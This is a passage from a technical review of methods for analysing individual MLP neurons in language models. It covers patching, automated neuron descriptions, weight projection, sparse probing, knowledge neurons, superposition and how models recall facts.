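If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The amount of self-repair varies greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeds the head's original contribution. Normalisation accounts for an estimated 30% of it, though this figure is only a rough indication.

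Some of the rest comes from a few MLP neurons that normally oppose the head's output and oppose it less when the head is missing. In Llama-7B, the strongest of the 11,008 neurons in the last layer made up for at least 10% of one head's contribution in over 40% of the cases tested. The neurons that do this vary with the text. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

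The five neurons that oppose agreement may work in the same way. If a researcher ablates only the head, these neurons lose much of the signal that activates them and stop favouring the wrong verb, which would partly offset the effect of the ablation. Ablating them together with the head prevents this, but components outside the circuit can still compensate. The second head in layer 15 is a likely candidate, and ablating both heads together would test whether it compensates.

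Rushing and Nanda think the search for circuits can still work despite self-repair, because components differ so much in importance that a partial repair will rarely hide a major one. It can still change whether a borderline component is judged important. The repair may be complete on a narrow set of prompts, so low necessity is weak evidence that a set is unimportant. Comparing the ablation result with the set's direct contribution can reveal the repair. Both studies ablated whole layers or attention heads, so they don't show how much self-repair lowers the measured necessity of a set of MLP neurons.

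### New sentences

Yao and colleagues tested the circuit on several kinds of sentence that they had not used to find it:

| Sentences | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original type | The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause | The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| Nothing in between | The guard | 67% | 78% |
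| From WikiText | The eyes of the monument | 73% | 82% |
| Original type with an adverb | The guard near the doctors often | Not reported | 42% |

The circuit also worked with words that had not been used to select it. Sufficiency was 82% with 13 new subject nouns and 85% with 36 new verb pairs. Adding adjectives or an opening phrase such as "At the office" made little difference.

The 80 sentences came from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and their partner sentences were written by hand. The results show that the circuit isn't limited to guards and doctors, but they are weaker evidence that it handles different sentence structures, because most of the 80 sentences have the same form as the original prompts, a noun followed by a prepositional phrase.

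Adding an adverb halves the circuit's sufficiency. After the swap, the gap still favours the original verb by 0.56, whereas the partner sentence has a gap of −3.87. Yao and colleagues suggest that the neurons after the head may be specific to predictions that follow a noun phrase. That can't be the full explanation, because sentences with an object relative clause end in a verb and the circuit still controls 80% of the gap in them. Searching for neurons at the adverb, with the rest of the circuit unchanged, would show whether the model uses different neurons in that position.

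A circuit can therefore pass a test that swaps in new words and still fail when one word is added to the prompt. Tests of a circuit should vary the structure of the prompts as well as the vocabulary, especially around the token where the model makes its prediction.

### The circuit changes while the behaviour stays the same

A circuit may also be valid only for one stage of training. Yao and colleagues repeated the search at the subject on earlier versions of Pythia-1B, saved during training. For each version they estimated k50, the smallest number of top-ranked neurons with at least 50% necessity and 50% sufficiency:

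| Training step | k50 |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 |
| 5,000 | 83 |
| 8,000 | 42 |
| 18,000 | 21 |
| 50,000 | 41 |
| 143,000 (final) | 31 |

The model had learned agreement by step 2,000, when it chose the right verb for both sentences in 99.0% of pairs. By the end, this had fallen to 94.8%, while the average gap had risen slightly from 3.21 to 3.48. Over the same period, the number of neurons needed fell by more than 90%, though not steadily. Of the 21 neurons at step 18,000, 18 were still in the final set.

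Two attention heads in layer 15 carried most of the information early in training, but the head in layer 13 had become the most important by step 18,000. Many of the neurons involved in agreement stayed the same but began to act through the layer 13 head.

They found a similar decline in ten training runs of the smaller Pythia-410M with different random starting points. In the eight ordinary runs, k50 fell from 345–766 at step 2,000 to 6–58 at the end. In the other two, training became unstable and k50 rose sharply again. One of these models needed 35 neurons at step 50,000 and 255 at the end, and only one of the original 35 was among the 255.

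A high k50 could also mean that the ranking is poor, since it takes more neurons to reach 50% with a bad ranking. Yao and colleagues checked this for Pythia-1B by computing the gradients in a second way, and the circuit still became more concentrated. They hypothesise that the diffuse early circuit serves as a scaffold for a more specialised one. Even when a model's accuracy is stable, a circuit found in one version may not work in the next.

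### The "Texas" circuit

Arora and colleagues selected 23 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the "Texas" circuit for the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They chose these neurons partly by their automatic descriptions, and tested them in small groups rather than all together.

To get the 257 candidates, they scored each neuron by its effect on the sum of the five highest logits and kept those that accounted for at least 0.5% of that sum. They also excluded 12 neurons by hand because these appeared in every task and at many token positions.

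The researchers tested the six groups by multiplying the activations in each by a factor between −4 and 4. Scaling five of the groups changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted their supposed roles. Scaling the sixth, made up of neurons for the idea of a state, did not. A factor of −4 reverses a neuron's effect and makes it four times as strong, so the test shows what the neurons can do to the output, which may be more than they do in a normal run. The researchers also chose the factor separately for each group, which made it easier to find one that changed the answer.

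Their evidence for a single neuron is stronger. Neuron 8079 in layer 23 had the highest score in the group for naming a capital. They scaled its activation between zero and twice its normal value on all 50 questions in their dataset. For most questions, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". This range is moderate, and the effect was not limited to the question about Dallas.

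Selecting by description made the circuit readable, but it introduced two problems. First, a description can predict a neuron's activations well and still miss what the neuron does in a particular task. A language model had written the descriptions from text that activates each neuron, and a program had chosen the one that best predicted the neuron's activations. In the same model, neuron 10436 in layer 28 matters for addition when the sum ends in 7, but its description is about the format of years in discussions of US presidents. Anyone choosing arithmetic neurons by description would probably have missed it. Similarly, the 234 neurons left out of the "Texas" circuit may include some that are just as important as the 23 selected.

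Second, the six groups match categories that an earlier study found in a different model. This could mean that the two models solve the problem in similar ways, but with 257 descriptions to choose from, it would be easy to find 23 that fit categories known in advance.

The group tests can't settle this, because Arora and colleagues don't report necessity, sufficiency or a random control for the 23 neurons together. One suitable control would be to draw groups of the same size from the other 234 neurons, scale them over the same range, and count how often the answer changes.

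## How patching compares with other ways of analysing neurons

A patch tests only whether the difference in a neuron's activation between two prompts changes a particular output. It does not show what else activates the neuron, or what the neuron does on other text. The automatic descriptions used for the "Texas" circuit are meant to show what else activates a neuron. Other methods involve reading a neuron's weights, training classifiers on its activations, or looking for neurons tied to single facts. None requires a matched pair of prompts, which is a large part of their appeal.

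### Describing neurons by what activates them

The simplest way to study a neuron is to collect the passages on which it is most active and look for what they have in common, as Miller and Neo did for neuron 892. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues automated this for all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023), they ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through the model and recorded how strongly each neuron responded to each token. For each neuron, they then showed GPT-4 the five excerpts that activated it most and asked for a short description.

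They scored each description by having GPT-4 predict, from the description alone, the neuron's activation on every token of ten excerpts, five with very high activations and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

Collecting the excerpts takes little compute, because one pass over the text covers every neuron in the model. Scoring takes much more, because it requires a guess for each token in ten 64-token excerpts for each of 307,200 neurons, or nearly 200 million guesses. Later systems use models fine-tuned to write descriptions and to guess activations, and keep the best of several candidate descriptions for each neuron.

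Most of the descriptions were poor. OpenAI's announcement of the same title reports that over 1,000 neurons had a description scoring at least 0.8, but that most of these neurons were not very interesting. It also points out that the descriptions cover only the input. A neuron that is active on full stops would get the same description whether it made a capital letter more likely or helped to count sentences.

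A description can score highly even when it is too broad. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a unit that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Guesses based on the description "the word stop" can still correlate highly with the real activations, because the test hardly ever includes "stop" without "don't" or "won't" before it. The excerpts with high activations all contain "don't stop" or "won't stop", and a random excerpt rarely contains "stop" at all.

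### Testing the descriptions

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) looked for such cases. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, they had a language model write sentences containing words that fit the description, and they searched a large corpus for words that activate the neuron.

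On average, 64% of the words that fit the description activated the neuron, and 50% of the words that activated the neuron fit the description. For example, the neuron described as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" and in a sentence about Philadelphia, but not on "Thursday". Among these 300 neurons, higher GPT-4 scores did not go with better results in the new test (the correlation was −0.1).

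The 50% figure is partly due to a strict definition. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as active, while GPT-4 had written its descriptions from the highest activations, so a description can be right about strong responses but wrong about weak ones. The definition doesn't explain the 64% figure, because in those cases the neuron didn't respond at all to words it should have responded to.

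Huang and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the neurons as their descriptions suggest. Suppose a group of neurons represents years. If the prompt is "The year after 2023 is" and these neurons are set to the values they take for the year 2000, the model should output 2001. This is ordinary patching, except that the researchers used the descriptions to choose the neurons. The actual tasks included converting miles to kilometres, comparing numbers, changing the tense of a verb and naming capitals. For each task, they ranked the neurons in a layer by how well a relevant description scored for each one, patched the top few per cent, and repeated this with increasingly large shares of the layer.

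On most tasks, neurons chosen by description did no better than random ones, except for the group described as responding to numbers. Choosing neurons that are active on the relevant words in the test prompts and inactive on the other words is much simpler, and it worked far better on every task. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect of patching the whole layer. However, that is still 1,280 neurons, and the first MLP block affects almost anything that depends on the identity of a word.

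Huang and colleagues found no task in which a single neuron was enough to change the model's answer, and they concluded that individual neurons are not the best unit for studying causal effects. However, their criterion was strict: a patch succeeded only if the output matched the one expected from the other prompt. Neuron 892 recovers half of a logit difference, and a patch with that effect can fail this test if the original token still has the higher logit. Their results are stronger evidence against choosing neurons by description than against using neurons as the unit of analysis.

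### Do most neurons have one meaning?

Descriptions may be poor partly because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. *NeuronScope* (2026) therefore describes a neuron's meanings separately instead of summarising them in one sentence. It breaks a broad first description into small parts, groups these into separate meanings, and revises each one by checking it against the neuron's activations.

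Nick Cammarata, who had the original idea of using GPT-4 to explain neurons, now thinks the field has exaggerated the problem. On 15 October 2026, he published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay written at the interpretability company Goodfire. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he argues that most neurons have one main meaning and that researchers missed this because of poor tools and a lack of imagination.

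His best-known example comes from InceptionV1, an early image model. One of its neurons responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and was long a standard example of a single neuron representing unrelated concepts. Cammarata now describes it as a detector of pointed, V-like shapes. The neuron also responds to fox faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. With enough imagination one can find something in common between any two things, so a description that covers cats and cars becomes credible when it also predicts the neuron's response to other images.

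He makes a similar case for language models. One neuron responded to "pr" and to long strings of seemingly random characters in web addresses. When he decoded the strings, they contained "pr" words too. When a neuron does have several meanings, he thinks they usually grew out of each other, which he calls recursive generalisation. For instance, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The rival explanation is superposition, in which a network stores unrelated things in the same neurons because they rarely occur together.

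The essay's figures, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. About 90% of "neuron poles" have one main function, often with minor related ones, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is presumably one sign of a neuron's activation. Counting the signs separately makes sense in a gated model because a negative activation reverses what the neuron adds to the residual stream. Cammarata reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3.

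He also went back to GPT-2 XL. According to Hindustan Times, he judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, whereas in 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the model's neurons. Sampling error on the new figure is only about four percentage points either way, but the two figures measure different things. The 1.7% would be about 5,200 neurons, three times as many as Huang and colleagues counted with scores of at least 0.8, so it must rest on some other criterion. The new figure depends on a judgement about what counts as one meaning. Mowshowitz, who considers the essay good work but the excitement about it overdone, makes the same point about comparing 1.7% with 90%.

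Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, disagrees with that judgement. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that he finds the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Part of this disagreement is about how to count meanings. Cammarata's scheme gives the neuron for "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself" one meaning with offshoots, while *NeuronScope*'s method might well list three.

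Nanda's other objection would apply even if everyone agreed on the counting. He worries that understanding part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture, since a neuron with a clear meaning alone may do something quite different in combination with others. Earlier results on the combined effects of neurons support this. DPO made models less toxic mostly through tiny changes in more than half of their neurons, which a list of each neuron's main function would not have predicted. The percentages also describe only what activates the neurons, and that kind of description failed the causal test in 2023.

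Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and a technical companion paper is still to come. Until it appears, nobody else can check how he sampled the neurons, who or what judged them, or whether the descriptions predict activations on new text. In Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Dean Ball is hopeful about the essay but warns that Cammarata may be wrong or may have misinterpreted a correct finding. For now, it is sensible for someone tracing a behaviour to try harder to find one meaning before calling a neuron polysemantic, and to keep testing the neuron's effect by patching.

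### Reading the weights

A second family of methods analyses what a neuron writes to the residual stream, without using any text. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) treats the residual stream as a distribution over the vocabulary that each MLP block updates. Projecting a neuron's output weights onto the vocabulary gives a list of the tokens it promotes. Miller and Neo later used this calculation for neuron 892.

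Geva and colleagues found that the tokens at the top of such a list often share a recognisable theme. They used this finding to steer GPT-2, which reduced the toxicity of its output by almost 50%.

The projection needs no text and little computation. Projecting all 184,320 neurons of GPT-2 Large takes about as many operations as running the model on 15,000 tokens. The result shows a neuron's potential effect on each token, but not when the neuron is active or how strongly.

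*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026), a single-author preprint about the last MLP block of GPT-2 Small, shows how much this omission matters. Balogh set aside 27 neurons that he considers to have general roles and added up the output vectors of the remaining 3,000 or so for 160 factual prompts. With the output weights alone, the right answer was never among the ten tokens that the sum promoted most. When he multiplied each vector by the neuron's actual activation, the right answer was in the top ten for 18 prompts. Most of these prompts had few plausible continuations, such as "300,000 km per", where "second" rose from rank 244 to rank 1.

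The projection also misses neurons that act through later components, such as query neurons, or through the final normalisation, as entropy neurons do. In gated models, it can give the wrong sign.

Steering makes output weights look like a more reliable guide to the model's normal behaviour than they are. Changing the activation of a neuron that promotes certain words will change how often those words appear, whether or not the neuron was responsible for them before. For example, DPO reduced toxicity mostly through neurons other than those whose output weights point most towards toxicity.

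Weights are more informative in combination with activations. Gurnee and colleagues studied five copies of GPT-2 trained from different random starts. They first compared activations, correlating every neuron in one copy with every neuron in the others over 100 million tokens. Between 1% and 5% of the neurons were "universal", meaning that neurons in the other copies responded to the same inputs. These neurons usually had a clear interpretation and fell into a few families. Some respond to a particular token, others to words beginning with a certain letter, to a position in the text or to its subject matter.

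Gurnee and colleagues then used the weights to help work out what the universal neurons do. Besides the neurons that promote or suppress a set of tokens and those that regulate the model's confidence, they found some that switch off an attention head by making it attend to the first token of the text. Projecting these neurons onto the vocabulary would reveal nothing, but they can be identified by the match between their output weights and the weights of the attention head that reads them.

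The low share of universal neurons also limits what a traced circuit is likely to reveal about other models. If at least 95% of neurons have no close counterpart in a copy that differs only in its random start, a list of neuron numbers describes only one trained model. The general pattern may still carry over. In the ten training runs of Pythia-410M, for example, agreement usually came to depend on fewer neurons, though not necessarily the same ones in each run.

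### Training a classifier on a few neurons

Probing starts from a property that the researcher has chosen, such as whether a text is in French or a noun is plural. The researcher labels a set of texts, records the model's activations on them, and trains a simple classifier (the probe) to predict the label. A sparse probe may use only a small set S of neurons:

predict "yes" if β_0 + sum over i in S of β_i·n_i > 0, where S has at most k neurons

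With k = 1, this finds the one neuron that best separates the two classes. If accuracy keeps rising as k grows, the information is spread over several neurons.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), which introduced the method for language models, probed for more than 100 properties in seven models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In early layers, detecting most properties required combinations of neurons, and each neuron belonged to several combinations. The middle layers seemed to have neurons dedicated to general context, including the language of the text. Larger models needed fewer neurons per property on average, though the trend differed between properties.

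Probing takes little more computation than one pass over the labelled text, and it works for properties that have no matching pair of prompts. Its weakness is that it also finds information the model doesn't use. Suppose a neuron is active after every plural subject and inactive after every singular one, but its output weights are perpendicular to everything that later components read. A probe would predict the subject's number perfectly from this neuron, even though patching it would not change the model's output.

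Balogh describes a real neuron that comes close to this, neuron 2123 in the last MLP block of GPT-2 Small. It is strongly active on 11.3% of tokens, often fragments of words, where the model is unsure how to continue. On those tokens, it reliably indicates which other neurons are active. Balogh compares it to a vote counter whose removal does not change the election, since setting the neuron to zero changes the model's perplexity by less than 0.1%.

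Redundancy could also explain the ablation result. Neuron 2123 is nearly always active with four others, and all five promote common words such as "the" and "in". Zeroing all five raises perplexity by only 0.2% overall, but by 2.4% on the tokens where the model is least certain. The neuron may therefore contribute to something the other four can almost do without it. Neither a probe nor ablation of the neuron alone would distinguish an idle neuron from a redundant one.

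A second weakness of probes is that they improve with any additional neurons. Huang and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a word fits a description, using F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. With one neuron, the probe scored 0.60 if the neuron's own description matched and 0.29 if the neuron was random. With 16 neurons, the scores were 0.73 and 0.69. At that size, you can learn almost nothing from a probe's success about the particular neurons in it, so sparse probes, like circuits, need to be compared with random sets of the same size.

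Selecting neurons by their activity can sometimes find the ones that cause a behaviour. The simple method that beat GPT-4's descriptions in the patching test selected neurons by their activity on the task's own prompts. Probing is most useful for finding candidate neurons, which the researcher then patches.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, wanted to find the neurons that express a particular fact, such as the capital of Ireland. They worked with BERT, an older model that fills in a blanked-out word, and scored each MLP neuron by integrated gradients:

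score of neuron i = n_i × average of ∂p(answer)/∂n_i as the neuron goes from 0 to n_i

The path starts at zero, so the score estimates how much zeroing the neuron would lower the answer's probability.

A neuron might score highly on one sentence because of the sentence's wording. Dai and colleagues therefore scored neurons on several paraphrases of the same fact and kept only those that scored highly on most of them. This left only a few neurons per fact. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%.

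These are relative changes, and they are smaller than the name "knowledge neurons" suggests. An answer's probability would fall from 60% to about 43%, and the answer would often remain the model's first choice. Niu and colleagues (2024) made this one of their main criticisms in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* They also applied the same search to grammar, for instance to the agreement between "this" or "these" and the following noun, and found neurons with effects of a similar size. Since the same search yields "knowledge neurons" for a grammatical rule, it is probably detecting neurons that help to produce a particular word, whether that word depends on a fact or on grammar. Niu and colleagues call the idea that such neurons store facts an oversimplification at best.

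Balogh's preprint adds a different criticism, that many of the neurons with the highest integrated-gradient scores are the same for different facts. He took the 20 highest-scoring neurons in the last MLP block of GPT-2 Small for each of 20 factual prompts. If these neurons stored facts, prompts about Paris, Jupiter and gold should have had different ones, but eight neurons each appeared in the top 20 for between 16 and 19 of the prompts. On average, 7.3 of each prompt's top 20 were among the 27 neurons with general roles, compared with about 0.18 expected by chance.

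The recurring neurons include 2, 2460 and 2600, each of which is active on about 80% to 90% of all tokens in Wikipedia text. This largely explains the result. The score compares a neuron's activation with zero, so a neuron that is active on nearly every token can score highly on nearly every fact. Comparing paraphrases doesn't remove such a neuron, because it will be active on all of them too. Removing it requires a comparison with other facts, which a corrupted prompt provides. Patching gives a score of zero to a neuron that has the same activation for Paris and Berlin.

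Balogh also tried this kind of patch. For five pairs of countries, he copied the activations of the top 20 neurons from one prompt into the other. The predicted capital never changed, and the probability of the other country's capital moved by less than 0.02 percentage points. Five pairs is a very small sample, and he treats the experiment only as an illustration, but the result is what one would expect from neurons that are equally active on both prompts.

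Surprisingly, zeroing the top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average, with increases in 17 of the 20 prompts. A positive score should mean that a neuron supports the answer, so removing the top scorers should lower its probability. The ranking may have used the absolute size of the scores and so included neurons that oppose the answer, but the preprint doesn't specify this. The neurons may also interact when several are missing. Balogh's explanation is that the neurons push the model towards common words, and that without them the information from attention comes through more clearly.

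Balogh concludes that knowledge neurons in this layer direct the model's processing and do not store facts. The evidence that they do not store facts is stronger than the evidence that they direct processing, and it covers only this layer. Causal tracing had already located the important MLP blocks in the middle of GPT-2 XL, at the subject of the sentence, so the last block of a small model is unlikely to store facts. The result may not apply to BERT either. After comparing paraphrases, Dai and colleagues found that facts about different relations, such as capitals and birthplaces, shared almost no knowledge neurons, whereas Balogh took a fixed top 20 neurons for each prompt.

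### The methods side by side

| Method | Question | What it needs | Cost | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | Does this neuron's change between two prompts alter the output? | A matched pair of prompts and a metric | One run per neuron, or three passes to estimate all of them | It misses neurons that are equally active on both prompts, and the result may hold only for that pair |
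| Activating examples and descriptions | On what text is the neuron active? | A large corpus and a language model to write the descriptions | One pass over the corpus, then many model calls per neuron | The top examples hide weaker and rarer uses, and do not show effects |
| Output weights | Which tokens can the neuron promote directly? | The weights alone | One matrix multiplication per layer | It misses neurons that act through later components, and gates can reverse the sign |
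| Sparse probing | Can a few neurons reveal a chosen property? | Labelled text | One pass over the text and a small classifier | The model may not use the information |
| Knowledge neurons | Which neurons raise the answer's probability, compared with zero? | A fact and several paraphrases of it | About 20 gradient passes per prompt and layer | Neurons that are active on every fact can score highly |

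The activating examples, the output weights and patching all link neuron 892 in GPT-2 Large to the token " an". This agreement is convincing because each method could have failed separately, but it is easier to reach for a neuron like this one, which acts late in the model and directly on one token.

Arora and colleagues found that neuron 10436 in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct matters for some additions, although its description is about years. The finding and the description may both be accurate. The description comes from general text, where bare sums are rare, so the neuron's role in arithmetic would rarely show up among its top examples.

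When such a conflict arises, a researcher can collect the activating examples again from the task's prompts, as Nikankin and colleagues did for arithmetic. The description from general text is still useful for identifying possible side effects. For example, switching off neuron 10436 to change how the model adds might also change how it handles dates, so it is worth testing dates first.

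## When a few neurons do not carry the behaviour

In GPT-2 Large, patching neuron 892 recovered as much of the logit difference as patching its whole layer. For many behaviours, no single neuron recovers nearly as much as its whole layer, and even the top-scoring neurons together may not.

### How the failure shows

Suppose that patching an MLP block recovers 60% of the behaviour, but the best of its 10,000 neurons recovers only 0.5%. The first thing to check is the metric. If it measures how often the model's top answer changes, a patch that shifts the logits without changing that answer scores zero. If the logit difference gives similar figures, the single-neuron recoveries can be added up. A sum near 60% means that the neurons contribute roughly independently, so ranking them one by one is still valid, but the list will be long. If the sum is far from 60%, later layers respond to several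 changes together differently than to each change alone, and the neurons need to be patched in groups.

Another sign is a recovery curve that rises slowly as the researcher patches more of the top-ranked neurons together. The ranking may be wrong, especially if it comes from gradients, so rescoring the top candidates by actually patching them can help. The researcher also needs a baseline curve, which can come from patching equally active neurons in random order. If the ranked curve is barely above the baseline, the ranking adds little and a different kind of unit is worth trying. If it is well above, a large set may still be useful for controlling the behaviour, as the 1,024 neurons for agreement in Pythia-1B were, but a list that long does not explain the behaviour.

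The chosen neurons may also change with each prompt. Two random lists of 100 neurons out of 50,000 share 0.2 neurons on average, so an overlap of 60 is strong evidence of a common mechanism. An overlap of two or three is harder to interpret, because if 1,000 neurons have almost equal scores, tiny differences decide which ones make the top 100, and either list may work on both prompts. Patching each list on the other prompt tests this. If a list works only on its own prompt, averaging the scores across prompts would hide the neurons that matter, so it is better to group the prompts by answer or type and repeat the search within each group.

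### Superposition

The usual explanation for these failures is superposition. A model can store more concepts than it has neurons if it represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations. A space with n dimensions can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but many more that are nearly perpendicular. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the hypothesis that this works as long as each concept is rarely active.

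Two neurons are enough to show why rarity matters. Suppose their activations can be negative, as in a gated model, and they store three concepts at equal angles:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

Later neurons read a concept by taking the dot product of the activations with the concept's direction and setting negative results to zero. If only A is active, the dot products are 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C. The negative values become 0, so the later neurons correctly detect only A. If A and B are both active, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the readings for A and B are only 0.5 each. This does little harm to the model's performance if A and B seldom occur together. The first neuron is polysemantic because it helps represent all three concepts, so patching it disturbs all three.

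The same picture accounts for slow recovery curves. Suppose the clean and corrupted activations differ only along a direction v of length 1, and later layers read along v too. Patching neuron i alone then gives

recovery of neuron i = v_i²

These squares add up to 1. If v points along a single neuron, that neuron recovers 100%. If v has 1,000 equal entries, each neuron recovers 0.1% and the top 100 recover 10%.

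A slow recovery curve does not prove superposition, however. A model could spread one concept over 1,000 neurons even if it had enough neurons to give each concept its own. Superposition requires more concepts than neurons, and a recovery curve for one behaviour does not show how many concepts the model represents. If Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main function, superposition may be less common than researchers have assumed.

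### Looking up an athlete's sport

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain how a model recalls facts, a behaviour in which they expected superposition. A model always has more facts to learn, and it never needs the facts about two people at the same token, so it can store them in overlapping directions. They used prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. Pythia 2.8B gave the correct sport a probability above 50% for all of them.

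The Google DeepMind team succeeded in finding the layers involved, as the second of its five posts describes. Attention in layers 0 and 1 combines the parts of the name at its last token. The MLP blocks of layers 2 to 6 then turn the name into a vector that contains the sport, and later attention heads, mainly one in layer 16, pass the sport on. The team built a linear classifier from that head's weights and the unembedding vectors of the three sports. When this classifier replaced everything from layer 16 onwards, accuracy was 98%. It was still 85% when the team gave the model only the name, removed attention from layer 2 onwards, and read the answer after layer 6. Guessing would give about 33%.

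That left five MLP blocks with about 50,000 neurons. These blocks must combine the first and last names, because Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both play basketball but a Michael Duncan might not. In the simplest scheme, each neuron would detect the full names of several athletes and output all the facts the model has stored about them. Each athlete would activate a different set of neurons, so the right facts would add up and the others would largely cancel.

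Google DeepMind tested this scheme in three ways. One test mean-ablated the paths between the five blocks, which should not hurt performance if every neuron reads the names directly. The model became significantly worse, especially when the ablated paths started at layer 2. This alone is weak evidence against the scheme, since layer 2 might change every name in the same fixed way and later blocks might rely on that change.

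The scheme also implies that the same neurons matter for every fact about one person. The team mean-ablated each neuron in turn and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan that the model answered correctly. The neurons' effects on one fact hardly correlated with their effects on another, except for a moderate correlation between the year of his NBA draft and the year of an Olympics. Self-repair could blur this comparison, but it would have to be very uneven to hide a shared set of neurons.

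The last test asked where the model combines the names. For each neuron, with E for its average activation, the team calculated

excess = E(Michael Jordan) − E(other first name, Jordan) − E(Michael, other surname) + E(neither name)

The excess is zero if the neuron only adds up evidence from the two names and positive if it responds to the combination. The team compared the excess before and after the GELU to separate neurons that detect the combination from neurons that receive it from earlier neurons. The neurons acting directly on the layer 16 head accounted for a median of only 23% of the total excess, so much of the combining had happened earlier. The calculation involved many subjective choices, and the team did not want to rely on it too heavily, but it agrees with the other two tests.

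A more complicated hypothesis, in which early blocks scramble each name into an arbitrary code that later blocks look up, did little better. The early MLP blocks did remove about 60–70% of the names' additive structure, compared with 20–40% for blocks with shuffled weights. But pure scrambling would hide the sport until the lookup, whereas a trained classifier actually identified it more and more accurately from layer to layer. A mixture of scrambling and lookup is hard to rule out.

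The search did find one neuron with a recognisable role. Neuron 6045 in layer 5 is more active for baseball players than for other athletes, though it is also active on the word "goal" in "football goalkeeping". Mean-ablating it raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, which means the typical probability of the right answer fell from about 85% to 75%. The neuron partly amplifies a preference for baseball that is already in the residual stream, as neuron 892 seems to do for " an", so it can matter a good deal without explaining how the model finds the answer.

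After six or seven months of full-time work, Nanda and colleagues essentially gave up on explaining the lookup neuron by neuron. They suspect there may be little to find. Knowing Tim Duncan's sport does not help work out George Brett's, so a network that memorises both needs no meaningful intermediate steps. Small networks they trained to memorise arbitrary labels for pairs of integers were no easier to interpret, which suggests that Pythia's size was not the main obstacle. They recommend treating these early blocks as a lookup table and studying their output vector.

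These results rule out some simple arrangements of neurons, but they do not establish superposition. The five blocks had more than 30 neurons for every athlete in the study, so these facts alone did not require shared neurons. Nanda and colleagues expect that Pythia stores more than 50,000 facts in total, which would make sharing likely, but they did not count them.

### Several routes to the same fact

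If a model can produce a behaviour through more than one route, the neurons on any one route can look unimportant. Hochman and colleagues searched for such alternative routes using 2,000 factual prompts in each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers).

For each prompt, they found the layer after which the model needed no further processing of the subject. To do this, they copied the subject's representation after a given layer into all later layers, and looked for the earliest layer at which the model still gave the right answer. They then searched for a route to that layer that skipped some of the layers before it. Each layer on the route received the output of the previous layer on the route, and the skipped layers received activations from a prompt about another subject. Starting from the embedding, the search made the longest jump that preserved the answer, then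 repeated this from the new layer. To find an alternative route, they let the search run past the original end point.

| Average per prompt | Llama, main route | Llama, alternative | Qwen, main route | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer on the route | 4.6 | 13.9 | 8.0 | 18.1 |
| Steps, counting the embedding | 5.9 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 10.5 |
| Layers skipped | 0.7 | 6.5 | 2.0 | 10.4 |

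The search found an alternative route for 80% of the prompts in Llama and 83% in Qwen. In about a third of cases, the start of one route could also be joined to the end of the other to make a new route. The last representation in a route was often not enough to produce the fact on its own. When the researchers supplied only that representation and corrupted the earlier ones, Llama failed on 44.5% of the main routes and Qwen on 56%.

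The main routes are less scattered than the paper's title suggests, at least in Llama, where only 33% of them skip any layer, compared with 79% in Qwen. The evidence for redundancy is stronger, but it comes from runs in which the intervention forces the model off its usual route. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not use the alternative routes in normal runs. The position of these routes also depends on the method. The average end point in Llama moved from layer 13.9 to 17.7 when the skipped layers received a copy of the last good representation instead of another subject's activations.

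Spare routes are another reason to ablate candidate neurons together. The study patched the subject's whole representation, so it doesn't show whether each layer on a route depends on one neuron or thousands, and it provides no evidence for or against superposition.

### Sparse autoencoder features

If concepts are directions, the obvious remedy is to find the directions. An SAE learns them from a large collection of activation vectors. For an activation vector h, it computes

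f = max(0, W_enc·h + b_enc)

reconstruction = W_dec·f + b_dec

and training minimises

|h − reconstruction|² + λ·(sum of the entries of f)

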